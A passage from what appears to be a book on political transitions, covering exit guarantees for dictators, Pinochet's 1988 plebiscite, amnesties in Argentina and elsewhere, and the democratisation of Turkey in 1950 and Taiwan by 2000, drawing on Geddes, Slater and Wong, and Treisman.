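| Terms of leaving | Chance of prosecution | Value of leaving | He leaves if the risk of overthrow exceeds |
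|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 50% | −30 | 43% |
| Amnesty with an even chance of repeal | 30% | −10 | 37% |
| Reliable amnesty | 10% | 10 | 30% |
| Reliable amnesty and a post | 10% | 40 | 20% |

The reliable amnesty changes this ruler's decision only if he puts the risk of overthrow between 30 and 43 per cent. Below that range he stays anyway. Above it he would have left without an amnesty, so his opponents gain nothing by giving up a trial. They have to guess how he rates the risk, and he has good reason to seem more secure than he is.

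### Why officers leave sooner than party bosses

Dictators depend on other people, whose interests this calculation leaves out. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, argued that those people's prospects explain much of how dictatorships end. In her account, most professional officers care more about the unity and survival of the armed forces than about running the government. She modeled their choice as a game in which each faction mainly wants to be on the same side as the other. In her example, the larger faction slightly prefers being in the barracks (5 points) to ruling (4 points). The smaller faction has the opposite preference, but a faction that attempts a coup alone and fails gets −20.

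When a quarrel threatens to split a military government, most officers would rather return to barracks together. They keep their ranks and salaries there, and nervous new governments often raise military budgets.

Unlike soldiers, party officials have no barracks to return to when they leave office. In Geddes's example, factions of a ruling party get 8 points each when they share office. A faction that loses a struggle inside the party still gets 3 while the party governs, but all the factions get nothing if they all leave office. Their quarrels therefore rarely bring the party down. A personal ruler's followers have even more reason to stay loyal, since those who break with him risk poverty, prison or murder, and few followers have a career to return to if he falls.

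Geddes tested this on 163 regimes that had existed since 1946. The durations in the table are her averages for regimes that had ended by 1998. The other columns come from a later dataset of 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) uses that dataset to examine what happened to leaders when their regimes fell. It counts a leader as unpunished if he escaped exile, prison and death immediately after the fall.

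| Kind of regime | Average duration | Leaders unpunished after a change to democracy | Leaders unpunished after a change to a new dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 8.8 years | 63% | 37% |
| Personal | 15.1 years | 36% | 16% |
| Single-party | 22.7 years | 80% | 36% |

The figures for personal rulers fit the theory well. These rulers faced the worst prospects on leaving office, and when their regimes fell, force was involved more than 80 per cent of the time. Geddes and colleagues suggest that a promise of immunity means little to such a ruler, because he has usually weakened any army or party that could have enforced it. Since he won't negotiate, his opponents' main option is force. Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to force gave way to a democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or because insiders changed the rules.

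Fear of punishment cannot explain the whole pattern. Party leaders were the safest after a change to democracy, yet their regimes lasted longest. They had offices to lose, and many had no other career, so it matters whether a party expects to survive an electoral defeat.

The gap in durations is also partly a result of how Geddes sorted the cases. Where a regime changed over time, she classified it by its later form. An officer who stays for fifteen years has had time to push his colleagues aside, so some juntas may have counted as personal regimes because they lasted, whereas the theory claims that personal rule is what made them last. She also left out regimes that lasted less than three years, most of them military, which narrows the gap by making military rule look longer than it was.

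### How Chile's commanders tied one another's hands

Geddes placed Chile between military and personal rule because General Augusto Pinochet dominated the government while the armed forces kept some autonomy. She writes that the other commanders had thought him a safe choice to lead the junta, partly because of his respect for rules and his wooden manner.

The junta that took power in Chile on 11 September 1973 consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile*, they took office for what they considered a strictly limited period, which would last as long as circumstances required. They set no date, and only they could judge the circumstances.

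Pinochet soon became president, but Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* that Pinochet never gained the same control over legislation. Rules that the junta adopted in 1974 and 1975 required unanimous agreement to pass laws. The army, navy and air force had long been separate organisations, and none wanted to take orders from another. Barros drew on transcripts of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him. The junta had met in secret, so earlier scholars had much weaker evidence of who could block whom.

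Still, Pinochet could sometimes get rid of a colleague who stood in his way if the other commanders agreed, which weakened each commander's veto. In July 1978 he and the other two commanders dismissed the head of the air force, General Gustavo Leigh, who had been pressing for a quicker return to civilian rule. Most of the air force's generals left with him.

Pinochet's power still had limits despite the dismissal. The navy and air force stopped him when he also tried to take over the junta's legislative powers. In Barros's account, the 1980 constitution was the compromise that settled this dispute, which is why it kept the junta as the legislature.

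These limits applied only among the commanders and did not protect ordinary Chileans. Barros found that before the constitution took effect, no institution restrained the commanders when they agreed, and the courts failed to protect people from the killings and disappearances that followed the coup. His *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* presents Chile as evidence that a dictatorship can bind itself, but it could do so only because changing a rule required every commander's agreement, whereas a single ruler can cancel his own rules at will.

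### The plebiscite of 1988

The government put the constitution to a vote in September 1980, without an electoral register and with the opposition barely able to campaign. It announced that 67 per cent had approved. The constitution gave Pinochet eight years as president from March 1981. The commanders would then propose one candidate for the next eight years, and voters could accept or reject him. If they rejected him, Pinochet and the junta would stay for one more year and hold an open election before leaving.

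Pinochet presumably expected to win that vote, and under the conditions of 1980 he probably would have. The conditions changed largely because of the Constitutional Court, which the new constitution had created. In 1985 the junta drafted a law that would have delayed an independent electoral court until after the plebiscite. The Constitutional Court ruled by a narrow majority that the electoral court had to oversee the plebiscite. It later required changes to the laws on voter registration, political parties and the conduct of the vote.

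Few people would have predicted this from the record of Chile's judges. *Judges Beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship* (Hilbink 2007) examines why judges whom democratic governments had trained and appointed supported the dictatorship so strongly. The Constitutional Court was a separate body, but its members had been appointed by the regime or by the Supreme Court, which was friendly to it. Pinochet could not simply overrule the Constitutional Court, because all the commanders, and then the voters, had to approve any constitutional amendment.

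In August 1988 the commanders nominated Pinochet, although Admiral José Toribio Merino of the navy and General Fernando Matthei, Leigh's successor, had suggested choosing a civilian. More than seven million people had registered to vote. For almost a month before the vote, each side had fifteen minutes of free television time a night.

On the evening of 5 October, the government announced early returns that put Pinochet ahead and then delayed further results. The opposition parties' own count showed him losing. Shortly after midnight the commanders met him at the presidential palace. On the way in, Matthei told reporters it was fairly clear to him that the "No" had won. By Matthei's later account, Pinochet then asked them to sign a decree giving him emergency powers, and they refused. The government conceded that night. About 56 per cent of valid votes were against him.

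After Matthei's remark, any claim of victory would have meant an open quarrel between the services. He also had little to lose by making it. If the "No" won, the air force would keep its planes, its budget and a place in the constitutional order. If he helped to overturn the result, he would share the blame for whatever followed and serve under an army general who no longer needed his signature. Pinochet had far more to lose, but he could not stay in power without his colleagues' support.

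It took both the constitution and the other commanders to remove Pinochet. The constitution made departure the default, much as the 1934 act had done in the Philippines, and the commanders' vetoes kept Pinochet from changing it alone. If he and the other commanders had all wanted to cancel the result, the vetoes would not have stopped them.

Pinochet appeared on television the next day, back in uniform after a month in civilian suits. He said that Chileans had decided only who should lead the country towards the constitution's full application (Barros 2002, *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*). Parts of the left demanded his immediate resignation. He stayed for another year and five months, as the constitution allowed, and handed over to the elected president, Patricio Aylwin, on 11 March 1990.

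### What the officers kept

Chile's constitution let Pinochet remain army commander for eight more years, and the new president, Patricio Aylwin, could not dismiss him or the heads of the other services. Aylwin's coalition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats, but the outgoing regime appointed nine more senators, which left the coalition with a minority of 22 out of 47. A law guaranteed the armed forces a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue, and the junta's 1978 amnesty covered most crimes from the regime's first four and a half years.

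These terms were partly negotiated. In 1989 the government and opposition agreed on constitutional changes, which voters approved by a large majority in July. The changes included raising the number of elected senators from 26 to 38 and weakening the military's hold on the National Security Council. The opposition accepted the rest of the terms because it wanted the handover to go ahead, and it could reasonably fear that demanding more would put the election at risk.

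Pinochet used his position to defend himself and his officers. In 1989 he warned that the rule of law would end if anyone touched one of his men. After judges and legislators began looking into army payments to his son, he put the army on alert in December 1990, and in May 1993 soldiers in combat dress appeared outside army headquarters in central Santiago. President Eduardo Frei, Aylwin's successor, later asked the state's lawyers to drop the case, and they did.

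In March 1998 Pinochet gave up his command and became a senator for life. British police arrested him in London that October on a Spanish judge's warrant, and Chilean guarantees could not protect him there. Britain sent him home in 2000 on health grounds. By then Chilean judges had found a way around the amnesty, which remained in force. Where a missing prisoner's body had never been found, they treated the case as a continuing kidnapping, which put it outside the period the amnesty covered. Courts convicted many of his officers, but he died in 2006 before any trial of his own had finished.

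In 2005, fifteen years after the handover, reforms abolished the appointed and lifetime senators and let the president dismiss the commanders. The constitution itself has lasted longer. Bagni's *I falliti momenti costituenti in Cile* describes how Chileans voted down two proposed replacements, the second in December 2023. The right had a majority in the body that wrote the second draft, so by then the vote was hardly a verdict on Pinochet.

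### Promises to the people who are leaving

An exit guarantee reverses the commitment problem. The public had to trust the ruler to leave, but once he has left, he has to trust his successors to keep the guarantee. They now control the police and the courts, and may win votes by putting him on trial.

Argentina's case shows that a promise of immunity may not protect rulers after they leave. *Authoritarian Regime and Transition Type Dataset* (Reiter 2009) classes the end of military rule there in 1983 as a collapse, because defeat by Britain in the Falklands the year before had disgraced the officers. In September 1983, weeks before an election, they granted themselves an amnesty. The new Congress annulled it that December, and in 1985 a court convicted five of the nine commanders from the first three juntas, sentencing two of them, Jorge Videla and Emilio Massera, to life in prison.

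The elected government, worried about the army, granted the next protections. A law of December 1986 gave prosecutors sixty days to bring new cases. After officers mutinied at Easter 1987, another law excused most of those who had followed orders. President Carlos Menem pardoned the convicted commanders in 1990. These guarantees lasted longer, but Congress annulled the two laws in 2003 and the Supreme Court struck them down in 2005. Courts have since convicted more than a thousand people, and Videla died in prison in 2013, aged 87.

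Geddes wrote in 1999 that no democratic government had prosecuted more than a few people for crimes under the old regime, with or without an amnesty. Argentina has since done so. She also noted that South Korea punished its former rulers unusually severely, although its officers had governed more successfully than most. Her later dataset misses trials like these because it records only what happened to leaders immediately after they fell.

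A fifteen-year guarantee may be enough for a general of seventy but offers much less to a captain of thirty-five. In Argentina, the officers who rebelled over the trials were mostly below the top ranks.

Public consent may make an amnesty more durable. Uruguay's parliament passed one in 1986, voters upheld it in a 1989 referendum, and a 2009 vote to annul it narrowly failed. Even so, parliament made prosecutions possible again in 2011.

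Rulers who have watched this happen have good reason to prefer a guarantee they can enforce themselves, which is the main appeal of a reserved power. While Pinochet commanded the army, he did not need to trust Aylwin. But a ruler who can enforce his own protection can often use the same means to overrule the government, so the safest terms for him are also the most likely to make the handover one in name only. Nigeria's officers had less to rely on in 1993, when some may have doubted that any clause would restrain a President Abiola.

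### What a guarantee buys and what it costs

Departing rulers have often written their own terms. According to Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), more than two-thirds of new democracies since the Second World War began under a constitution written by the outgoing regime. Former dictators were less likely to be punished under such a constitution. These democracies also redistributed less to the poor than those that started with a constitution of their own, which helps to explain why wealthy supporters of a dictatorship might accept its end.

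This does not prove that the documents protected anyone, because a regime strong enough to write the next constitution is probably also strong enough to deter a prosecution, and one that has just lost a war can do neither. Geddes describes a similar argument by the political scientist Felipe Agüero, who contrasted the militaries of Chile and Brazil, which secured a continuing role, with those of Argentina and Greece, which had little to bargain with. She agrees that strong rulers can negotiate better terms, but thinks those terms may matter only briefly.

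The case for guarantees is that refusing them may prolong a dictatorship by years. Geddes thought that amnesties and similar concessions "may well have hastened the transitions". Mass protests by Chile's opposition between 1983 and 1986 failed to remove Pinochet. By accepting his constitution, the opposition got an elected president, a commission that investigated the killings and, after a long wait, most of the power it had initially gone without. It probably could not have done better in 1989, when it had won a vote but commanded no troops.

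The bargain also harmed people who had no part in making it. The dictatorship killed or abducted more than 3,000 people, and for most of the 1990s their relatives could not bring the men responsible to court. Voters had chosen Aylwin's coalition, but its bills still needed the consent of senators they had not elected. Generous terms also make the next coup less risky, because other officers see that they can seize power, kill people and retire comfortably.

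Personal immunity denies justice to victims but leaves the new government free to decide everything else, whereas a reserved power such as a bloc of appointed senators affects every citizen and every later law. If a ruler will leave in exchange for his safety alone, his opponents have no reason to give him a veto as well, though he may doubt his safety without one. A possible compromise is to give him a power that expires, as with Pinochet's eight more years in command of the army. It helps if the expiry is automatic. Chile's appointed senators could vote on proposals to abolish their own seats, and they blocked reform for years.

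The settlement that ended white minority rule in South Africa promised amnesty for political crimes, and the new parliament made it conditional on full disclosure. Of some 7,000 people who applied, most of them already in prison, 849 received it. Victims' families learned things that no trial would have uncovered. The threat of prosecution was supposed to make people confess, but the state then charged very few of those who had stayed silent or whose applications had failed.

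## Ruling parties that let themselves be voted out: Turkey in 1950 and Taiwan by 2000

A ruling party has more reason than a junta to avoid an election it might lose. Turkey's Republican People's Party and Taiwan's Kuomintang each held such an election, lost it and handed over the government. Neither was losing a war or facing a revolution, and neither had negotiated an amnesty for its leaders. Both had justified one-party rule as preparation for a freer political system.

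### Two opposition parties that lasted months

Mustafa Kemal (later Atatürk) proclaimed the Turkish republic in October 1923, after winning a war against the armies that had occupied parts of the country. His party set out to modernise Turkey quickly, and within five months it abolished the caliphate, the highest office in Sunni Islam. Karpat (2016) writes in *Turkey's Politics*, first published in 1959, that the republic kept parliamentary government as an ideal for later, once the country had the "cultural and material foundations" for it. This condition for ending the party's rule had no measure or date, and the party itself judged whether it had been met.

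The constitution of 1924 promised broad individual rights but concentrated all power in the National Assembly, which the party controlled. Karpat's chapter *The Beginning of Liberalization and the Establishment of Opposition Parties* explains that citizens therefore had no way to enforce those rights. The government defended its restrictions as a practical necessity while it carried out reforms.

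In November 1924 several heroes of the war of independence, including General Kâzım Karabekir, founded the Progressive Republican Party. It wanted slower reform and less power for Atatürk, and its programme promised respect for religious beliefs. The following February a Kurdish sheikh led a revolt in the east, partly in the name of religion. A new prime minister, İsmet İnönü, obtained emergency powers from the Assembly, and in June 1925 the government closed the party, accusing it of encouraging religious reaction. Little evidence linked its leaders to the revolt. A year later a special court hanged several of the party's former deputies over a plot to kill Atatürk.

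The second opposition party was Atatürk's own idea. In August 1930, with crop prices collapsing, he asked his old friend Fethi Okyar to found a Free Republican Party that would criticise İnönü's economic policy but remain loyal to the republic. Atatürk's sister joined. When Okyar visited İzmir in September, huge crowds met him, and police fired on demonstrators and killed a boy. In the October local elections the new party won only about 30 of some 500 municipalities, and Okyar accused officials of cheating. Republican leaders saw the party as a shelter for enemies of secularism and pressed Atatürk to take sides. Okyar was unwilling to oppose Atatürk personally, so he dissolved the party on 17 November, after 97 days.

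So the experiment ended because the opposition proved popular. Some of its supporters probably did want to undo the reforms, but many were farmers and traders with ordinary complaints about taxes and prices. The party took their enthusiasm as a sign that the country was not ready, which meant the public could show it was ready only by not wanting a change of government. Gowon would later treat the revival of politics in Nigeria in much the same way.

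### The opening of 1945 and the fraud of 1946

İnönü became president when Atatürk died in 1938. He kept Turkey out of the Second World War until February 1945, when it declared war on Germany and Japan to qualify for the United Nations. On 19 May 1945 he announced that democratic principles would gradually gain a larger place as wartime conditions disappeared.

On 7 June four deputies from his party asked it to restore the rights in the constitution and allow other parties. They included Celâl Bayar, a former prime minister, and Adnan Menderes, a landowner who had been fighting the government's land reform bill. They argued that fear of a reactionary backlash and then the war had justified the restrictions, but that the war was over and the intellectuals and peasants were now ready for democracy. The party itself had argued that democracy depended on the country being ready, but the four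 deputies were now judging that readiness themselves.

The party's deputies rejected the proposal after seven hours in closed session. Karpat suggests that most deputies may have found it too radical, or that the leadership may have wanted to drive the four out so that they would form a real opposition. The second explanation fits what followed, though the leaders may not have planned that far ahead. The party expelled three of the four that autumn, and Bayar resigned. On 1 November İnönü told the Assembly that the country's only shortcoming was the lack of an opposition party. Bayar and his colleagues founded the Democrat Party in January 1946.

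The government then brought the next general election forward by a year, to 21 July 1946, before the Democrats could organise across the country. People voted in the open, while officials counted the ballots in secret. The Republicans took 395 of the 465 seats and the Democrats 64. Officials then destroyed the ballots, so nobody can say what an honest count would have shown. This may have hurt the Republicans too, because they didn't learn how much support they had lost.

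### From the July declaration to the defeat of May 1950

İnönü's next prime minister, Recep Peker, treated the Democrats as troublemakers and wanted to suppress them. In the summer of 1947 İnönü met Peker and Bayar separately to hear their complaints. In a declaration on 12 July he rejected the charge that the Democrats were plotting revolution, and said that officials must treat both parties equally and that he had the same duty to each. A group of Republican deputies turned against Peker, and he resigned in September with the Democratic Party still in existence.

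The remaining dispute was over how to count votes. A 1948 law introduced a secret ballot and an open count, but the Democrats still did not trust elections run by government officials. With the Democrats' support, the Assembly passed a new electoral law in February 1950 that put judges in charge at every level, so the president could no longer quietly fix the result.

On 14 May 1950 the Democrats won 55.2 per cent of the vote and 416 of the 487 seats. The Republicans won 39.6 per cent and 69 seats. Three days later, the Otago Daily Times' *Government Party Ousted In Turkish General Election* (1950) reported that the prime minister and nine other ministers had lost their own seats. Seats differed so much from votes because the electoral system normally gave every seat in a province to the leading party. The Republicans had kept this system because they expected to benefit from it. If seats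 had been proportional to votes, they would still have lost, but with about 193 seats.

İnönü gave up the presidency eight days after the vote and became leader of the opposition. The Democrats had promised during the campaign not to retaliate against the old regime, an informal exit guarantee that they kept only in part. They left İnönü free, but in 1953 they confiscated most of his party's property.

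### Why the party opened up, and why it left

Turkey's ruling party made at least three separate decisions. It allowed an opposition in 1945, gave it a fair election by 1950, and accepted the result. People often look for a single cause of Turkey's democratisation, but one cause may not explain all three decisions.

As an explanation, foreign pressure fits the first decision best. In March 1945 the Soviet Union gave notice that it would end its friendship treaty with Turkey, and in June it demanded territory in the east and bases on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. İnönü's May speech came between the two. Turkey needed Western support, and Karpat gathered from private information that Turkey's delegates to the founding conference of the United Nations had instructions to say that liberalisation was under way. The declaration of July 1947 came out on the day Turkey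 and the United States signed a military aid agreement.

But the United States did not require its allies to be democracies. Portugal, a dictatorship, became a founding member of NATO in 1949. Turkey was already receiving American aid by 1950, and another rigged election would probably have embarrassed Washington without ending the alliance. Turkish leaders could not have been sure of that in 1945, so the wish for American support is a good explanation of why they opened up the political system, but a weaker explanation of why they counted the votes fairly in 1950.

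Wartime discontent explains the scale of the defeat. The government had kept a large army mobilised, taken part of farmers' crops and let prices soar. It had also imposed a wealth tax that fell mainly on non-Muslims and ruined many of them. Teller (1950), in *Behind Turkey's Election Results*, an American magazine article written weeks after the vote, points to the cost of living and to resentment of an incompetent and repressive bureaucracy. These grievances gave the party a reason to give discontent an outlet, but also a reason to avoid a fair election. In 1945 it faced no uprising that it could not have put down.

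The split in the party began small, with only seven deputies voting against the government's budget in May 1945. But it produced opposition leaders İnönü could tolerate. Bayar had served Atatürk for years and was not going to bring back the caliphate, so losing to him was less frightening than losing to the crowds of 1930.

İnönü's convictions matter most in explaining the later decisions. Karpat thinks he at first had in mind "a rather limited democracy that would not challenge the Republican Party's rule". But in 1947 he defended the opposition's right to exist against his own prime minister, and in 1950 he left office when he might have tried to stay. His later conduct supports the view that he acted from conviction. As prime minister again in the 1960s, he faced down two attempted coups, and he left office after his government lost a budget vote in 1965.

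Most Republican leaders also seem to have expected to win in 1950, so the new electoral law appeared to carry little risk. By the time they learned otherwise, judges had certified the count and the Democrats had millions of supporters. İnönü could still have called in the army, but he could no longer claim to have won the election.

### Whether the party had meant it all along

In August 1946 Republican spokesmen claimed, "somewhat in a sudden change" as Karpat puts it, that their party had always intended to build a democracy like those of Western Europe, and cited the 1930 experiment as proof. Two years earlier the prime minister, Şükrü Saracoğlu, had predicted that Turkey's existing system would be a model for other countries after the war. In 1936 the party had merged its organisation with the state, making provincial governors its local chairmen, which is hard to see as preparation for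 losing an election. Some spokesmen in 1946 even said that Turkey had been a democracy for 23 years, which would mean that one-party rule had not been a period of training for democracy.

Not all of it was invented afterwards, though. The liberal constitution dated from 1924, and Atatürk did ask for an opposition in 1930. In 1935 the American scholar Henry Elisha Allen wrote that one might expect one-party rule to relax once the country was sufficiently enlightened. So the idea was circulating a decade before the party acted on it. It was vaguer than Sun's programme. Some leaders were probably more sincere about it than others, and they probably thought it need not happen in their lifetimes.

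Karpat is too generous to the one-party state. His claim that it had "no terror" is untenable given the special courts of the 1920s and the army's 1937–38 campaign in the Kurdish region of Dersim, which killed more than 13,000 people by the government's own figures. But his evidence on the promise is useful because it includes facts that are awkward for the party he admired.

Even a half-sincere promise had some effect. The four deputies of 1945 could quote the constitution and Atatürk when they demanded an opposition, which made it harder to call them traitors. That August, Menderes also cited the United Nations Charter, telling the Assembly that ratifying it obliged the government to remove its restrictions.

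### The coup of 1960

The Republicans had built a state with almost no checks on whoever controlled the Assembly. In 1950 they handed it to the Democrats, who had won 55 per cent of the vote and 85 per cent of the seats. The Democrats won again in 1954 and 1957, but Menderes, now prime minister, restricted the press and used the courts against his critics. In April 1960 his party gave a committee of its own deputies sweeping powers to investigate the Republicans.

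On 27 May 1960 a group of officers overthrew Menderes. They tried hundreds of Democrats on an island near Istanbul and hanged him and two of his ministers in September 1961. The officers held elections the next month, and İnönü, who had asked them to spare the condemned men, became prime minister of a coalition government. There is no good evidence that İnönü organised the coup. But he had warned the Democrats that revolution could become a legitimate right, and his party regained office after soldiers had banned its main rival.

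The new constitution created a constitutional court and a second chamber. The Republicans might have done well to create both before 1950. It also gave the army a continuing place in politics through a National Security Council and made the coup's leaders senators for life. The army forced out a government by memorandum in 1971, took power again in 1980 and forced out another government in 1997. Each time it claimed to be protecting the republic, having taken over the role of guardian that the party had given up.

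### Taiwan from local contests to the presidency

Taiwan's ruling party took much longer to lose power than Turkey's, and it knew far more about its voters. The Kuomintang allowed elections for county and town offices from 1950, but martial law banned new parties, so opponents could stand only as individuals. The party won most races through patronage and local factions, though it sometimes lost. In 1977 a crowd in the town of Zhongli burned down a police station over suspected cheating, and the independent candidate whose supporters had rioted won the county election.

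On 28 September 1986, opposition politicians meeting in a Taipei hotel founded the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which was illegal. President Chiang Ching-kuo chose not to arrest them. In October he told the publisher of the Washington Post that he would end martial law, which he did the following July. When he died in January 1988, his vice-president, Lee Teng-hui, became the first president born in Taiwan.

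The legislators from the mainland who had kept their seats under Taiwan's emergency rules left office by the end of 1991. In December 1992, voters in Taiwan elected the whole legislature for the first time. The table gives approximate shares of the vote.

| Election | Kuomintang | DPP |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature, 1986 (Taiwan's added seats only) | 70% | 22% |
| Legislature, 1989 (Taiwan's added seats only) | 60% | 28% |
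| Legislature, 1992 | 53% | 31% |
| Presidency, 1996 | 54% | 21% |
| Presidency, 2000 | 23% | 39% |

The Kuomintang lost the presidency in 2000 because of a quarrel over its nomination. James Soong, a popular former governor of Taiwan province, wanted to be the candidate, but Lee backed the vice-president, Lien Chan. Soong ran as an independent and took 37 per cent of the vote. He and Lien together won about 60 per cent, but the DPP's Chen Shui-bian won the presidency with 39. The chief of the general staff promised that the armed forces would obey the new president, and Chen took office on 20 May.

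The Kuomintang lost less than the Turkish Republicans had. It kept its majority in the legislature until the next election, could block much of Chen's programme and won back the presidency in 2008.

### Success and early warnings

Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022) describes Taiwan as the model case for a theory by the political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong. The theory starts from the fact that an army has to leave office to restore democracy, while a party can hold a free election and win it. Slater and Wong (2012) call this conceding to thrive. The more general term is concession from strength, in which a ruling party opens elections while it still expects to win them or survive a defeat.

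They argue that three things are needed. The party must be strong, usually because of its long connection with a capable state that has made people richer. It must get a clear signal that its power has peaked, such as a poor election result, an economic crisis, broad protests or a foreign patron's impatience. And its top leader must decide, even without the agreement of most of the party, that reform is the better way to keep power.

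An example with invented numbers shows why the strength and the warning have to come at the same time. Suppose staying in power is worth 100 to a party and being overthrown is worth 0. Losing a free election is worth 40 if the party reformed early, because it can recover in opposition, but only 10 if it waited until voters hated it.

| Party's position | Chance of winning a free election | Value of conceding | Chance of surviving without reform | Value of refusing |
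|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 90% | 94 | 98% | 98 |
| Just past its peak | 75% | 85 | 75% | 75 |
| Near collapse | 15% | 24 | 35% | 35 |

The party concedes only in the middle row. At its peak it has nothing to gain from the risk, and near collapse conceding would lead to its defeat. Slater and Wong call the middle position a "bittersweet spot". The example works only because the party's chance of surviving as a dictatorship falls sooner than its chance of winning votes. A party that lost its voters before it lost its police would never reach that position.

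The leader also has to recognise how much support his party has. The Kuomintang had more than three decades of local election results, so it could see that its support was slipping but still large. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, calls the opening a gamble that paid off, and mentions pressure from civil society, Taiwanese nationalists and the end of the Cold War. The last of these can explain only the later steps, since the Cold War was still going on in 1986.

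Scholars often credit Taiwan's democracy partly to Sun's doctrine, which had always promised constitutional government. Slater and Wong doubt that such a doctrine is necessary, because Indonesia's ruling party, Golkar, had no democratic tradition and still conceded free elections in 1999. Golkar is a fair counterexample, but its position was hardly strong. The election followed riots and an economic collapse that had brought down the dictator Suharto, and Golkar came second with 22 per cent of the vote, though it survived and stayed in later coalition governments.

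Turkey only partly fits the theory. The Republicans had the prestige of founding the state, a foreign warning and a leader willing to act on it. But they lacked a record of making people richer, and they had rigged the 1946 count, which hid the warning it would have given them. They expected to thrive, but lost the first fair election and did not win another parliamentary majority in the twentieth century.

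### Strong parties that did not concede

*The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong, 2013) identified the ruling parties of Singapore, Malaysia and China as three that were well placed to thrive if they democratised but had not done so. These cases are a fairer test of the theory than Taiwan, because the theory was not derived from them.

Singapore is the hardest case for this argument. The People's Action Party had governed since 1959, made the country rich and built one of the world's most capable states. In 2011 it had its worst result since independence, with 60 per cent of the vote, though it still took 81 of 87 seats. Slater and Wong wrote in 2012 that the party was in the "ideal position to concede and thrive", but it did not concede. It made some popular changes to housing and immigration policy and kept its restrictions on protest and the press. It won 70 per cent of the vote in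 2015, 61 per cent in 2020 and 66 per cent in 2025.

The warning may have been too mild, and Slater and Wong asked at the time whether it would be strong enough. But if observers can judge a warning's strength only by whether the party conceded, no case could contradict the theory. A review of their later book, *From Development to Democracy*, describes authoritarian strength as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of democratisation. That claim is easier to defend, and it means that strength alone is no reason to expect a concession. Singapore's leaders found that better policies could reverse a decline without political reform.

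Slater and Wong argue that Malaysia's ruling party, UMNO, missed its best opportunity to democratize in 1998. It lost power in 2018 in an election whose rules heavily favoured it, and a court later jailed its former leader for corruption. This is roughly what their theory predicts for a party that waits too long, except that UMNO was back in government within two years. China's Communist Party holds no competitive national elections, so it gets no clear signal of decline and has little reason to be confident that it would win one.

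### Treisman's catalogue of mistakes

The political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that most rulers who bring about democracy are carrying out a plan. For *Democracy by mistake* (2020), he began with 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, identified using eight definitions, and dropped 46 in which he could find no real democratic reform. He wrote a synopsis of each of the remaining 270 from histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables. He then rated how well the evidence fitted five theories of deliberate choice, such as sharing power to prevent a revolution, and assessed whether any of ten kinds of mistake had contributed.

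He defines a mistake as choosing one course when another feasible one had a better expected payoff, so a gamble that was sensible at the time but went wrong does not count. He gives an example in Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, a later essay for general readers. If one action has a 20 per cent chance of saving a regime and another has 10 per cent, choosing the second is usually a mistake, even though the first would probably have failed too.

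Averaged across the eight definitions, 74 per cent of episodes followed at least one probable mistake. In 23 per cent the rulers democratised deliberately without a probable mistake, and in 3 per cent they fell despite making no clear error. The share with a mistake ranged from 67 to 85 per cent across definitions. A research assistant who recoded 14 randomly chosen cases from the same sources also found mistakes in 12 of them.

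The ten categories of mistake are broad, which may inflate the total. They include repressing too much or too little and conceding too much or too little. Suppose a researcher had an independent 12 per cent chance of wrongly seeing each kind of mistake in any given case. He would find at least one in 72 per cent of cases, close to Treisman's figure, even if no mistake had mattered. But he would find two or more in only about a third of cases, and Treisman found them in half. Chance errors of this kind are therefore unlikely to explain everything, though a researcher who expects mistakes may find several in the same case.

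Treisman also studied only countries that democratised. His sample leaves out dictators who made the same mistakes and stayed in power, so his figures cannot show how often such mistakes lead to democracy. He acknowledges this and makes no general causal claim.

Treisman's account contradicts Slater and Wong's less than the titles suggest. He writes that a ruler who democratises because he expects to dominate a competitive system has not made a mistake. On that definition, Chiang Ching-kuo's 1986 choice was deliberate, and for the next ten years it worked as he could have hoped. Treisman does list Lee Teng-hui among leaders who undermined the regime that promoted them, and the Kuomintang expelled Lee in 2001. Choosing him may have been a mistake for the party's hardliners, but it was not obviously one for the party as an organisation, which won the 1992 and 1996 elections under his leadership.

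Turkey is harder to place. Treisman's *Online Appendix* dates one of the country's democratisations to 1946, the year of the rigged vote, and has no entry for 1950. Letting judges supervise the count in the fair election was a serious error if İnönü cared only about staying in office, but not if he valued a fair contest for its own sake, even though it turned out badly for his party. His conduct in 1947 and after 1960 makes it more likely that he did value a fair contest, while many of his colleagues had simply misjudged the voters. Keeping the winner-take-all system was a mistake either way, but the party lost only seats because of it and would have lost the government anyway.

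The Kuomintang made its own avoidable mistake in 1999, when it failed to settle the quarrel between Lien and Soong. The mistake decided which party would govern Taiwan, but it did not make the country democratic, because Taiwan already had free elections by then.

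## Protest and defection as forces that make rulers leave

İnönü and Chiang Ching-kuo allowed an opposition before it was strong enough to force them to. South Korea's rulers gave in to the opposition in 1987, after almost three weeks of demonstrations that the police could not control. Ferdinand Marcos fled the Philippines in 1986, three days after part of his army mutinied and crowds came out to protect the mutineers. The protesters in both countries were too weak to defeat the army by force.

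### Why armed rulers need other people

Rulers depend on soldiers to shoot when ordered, officials to collect taxes, and workers to produce something to tax. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) describes how large movements can break this cooperation. Serbian security forces refused orders to fire on crowds in 2000, white business owners in South Africa came to support the movement against apartheid, and Sudanese professional associations stopped cooperating with their government in 2019.

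This dependence usually does rulers little harm, because people decide whether to disobey based on what everyone else does. A soldier who refuses an order alone faces a court martial, but if his whole brigade refuses, there may be nobody to arrest him. The head of Chile's air force could contradict Pinochet in public in 1988 because he had an air force behind him, as few people do. Rulers also differ in how many people they need. A government funded by oil or gas, for example, can survive a long teachers' strike.

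### Ten people in a square

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a simple mathematical model of how people decide whether to join a protest. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must join before that person will.

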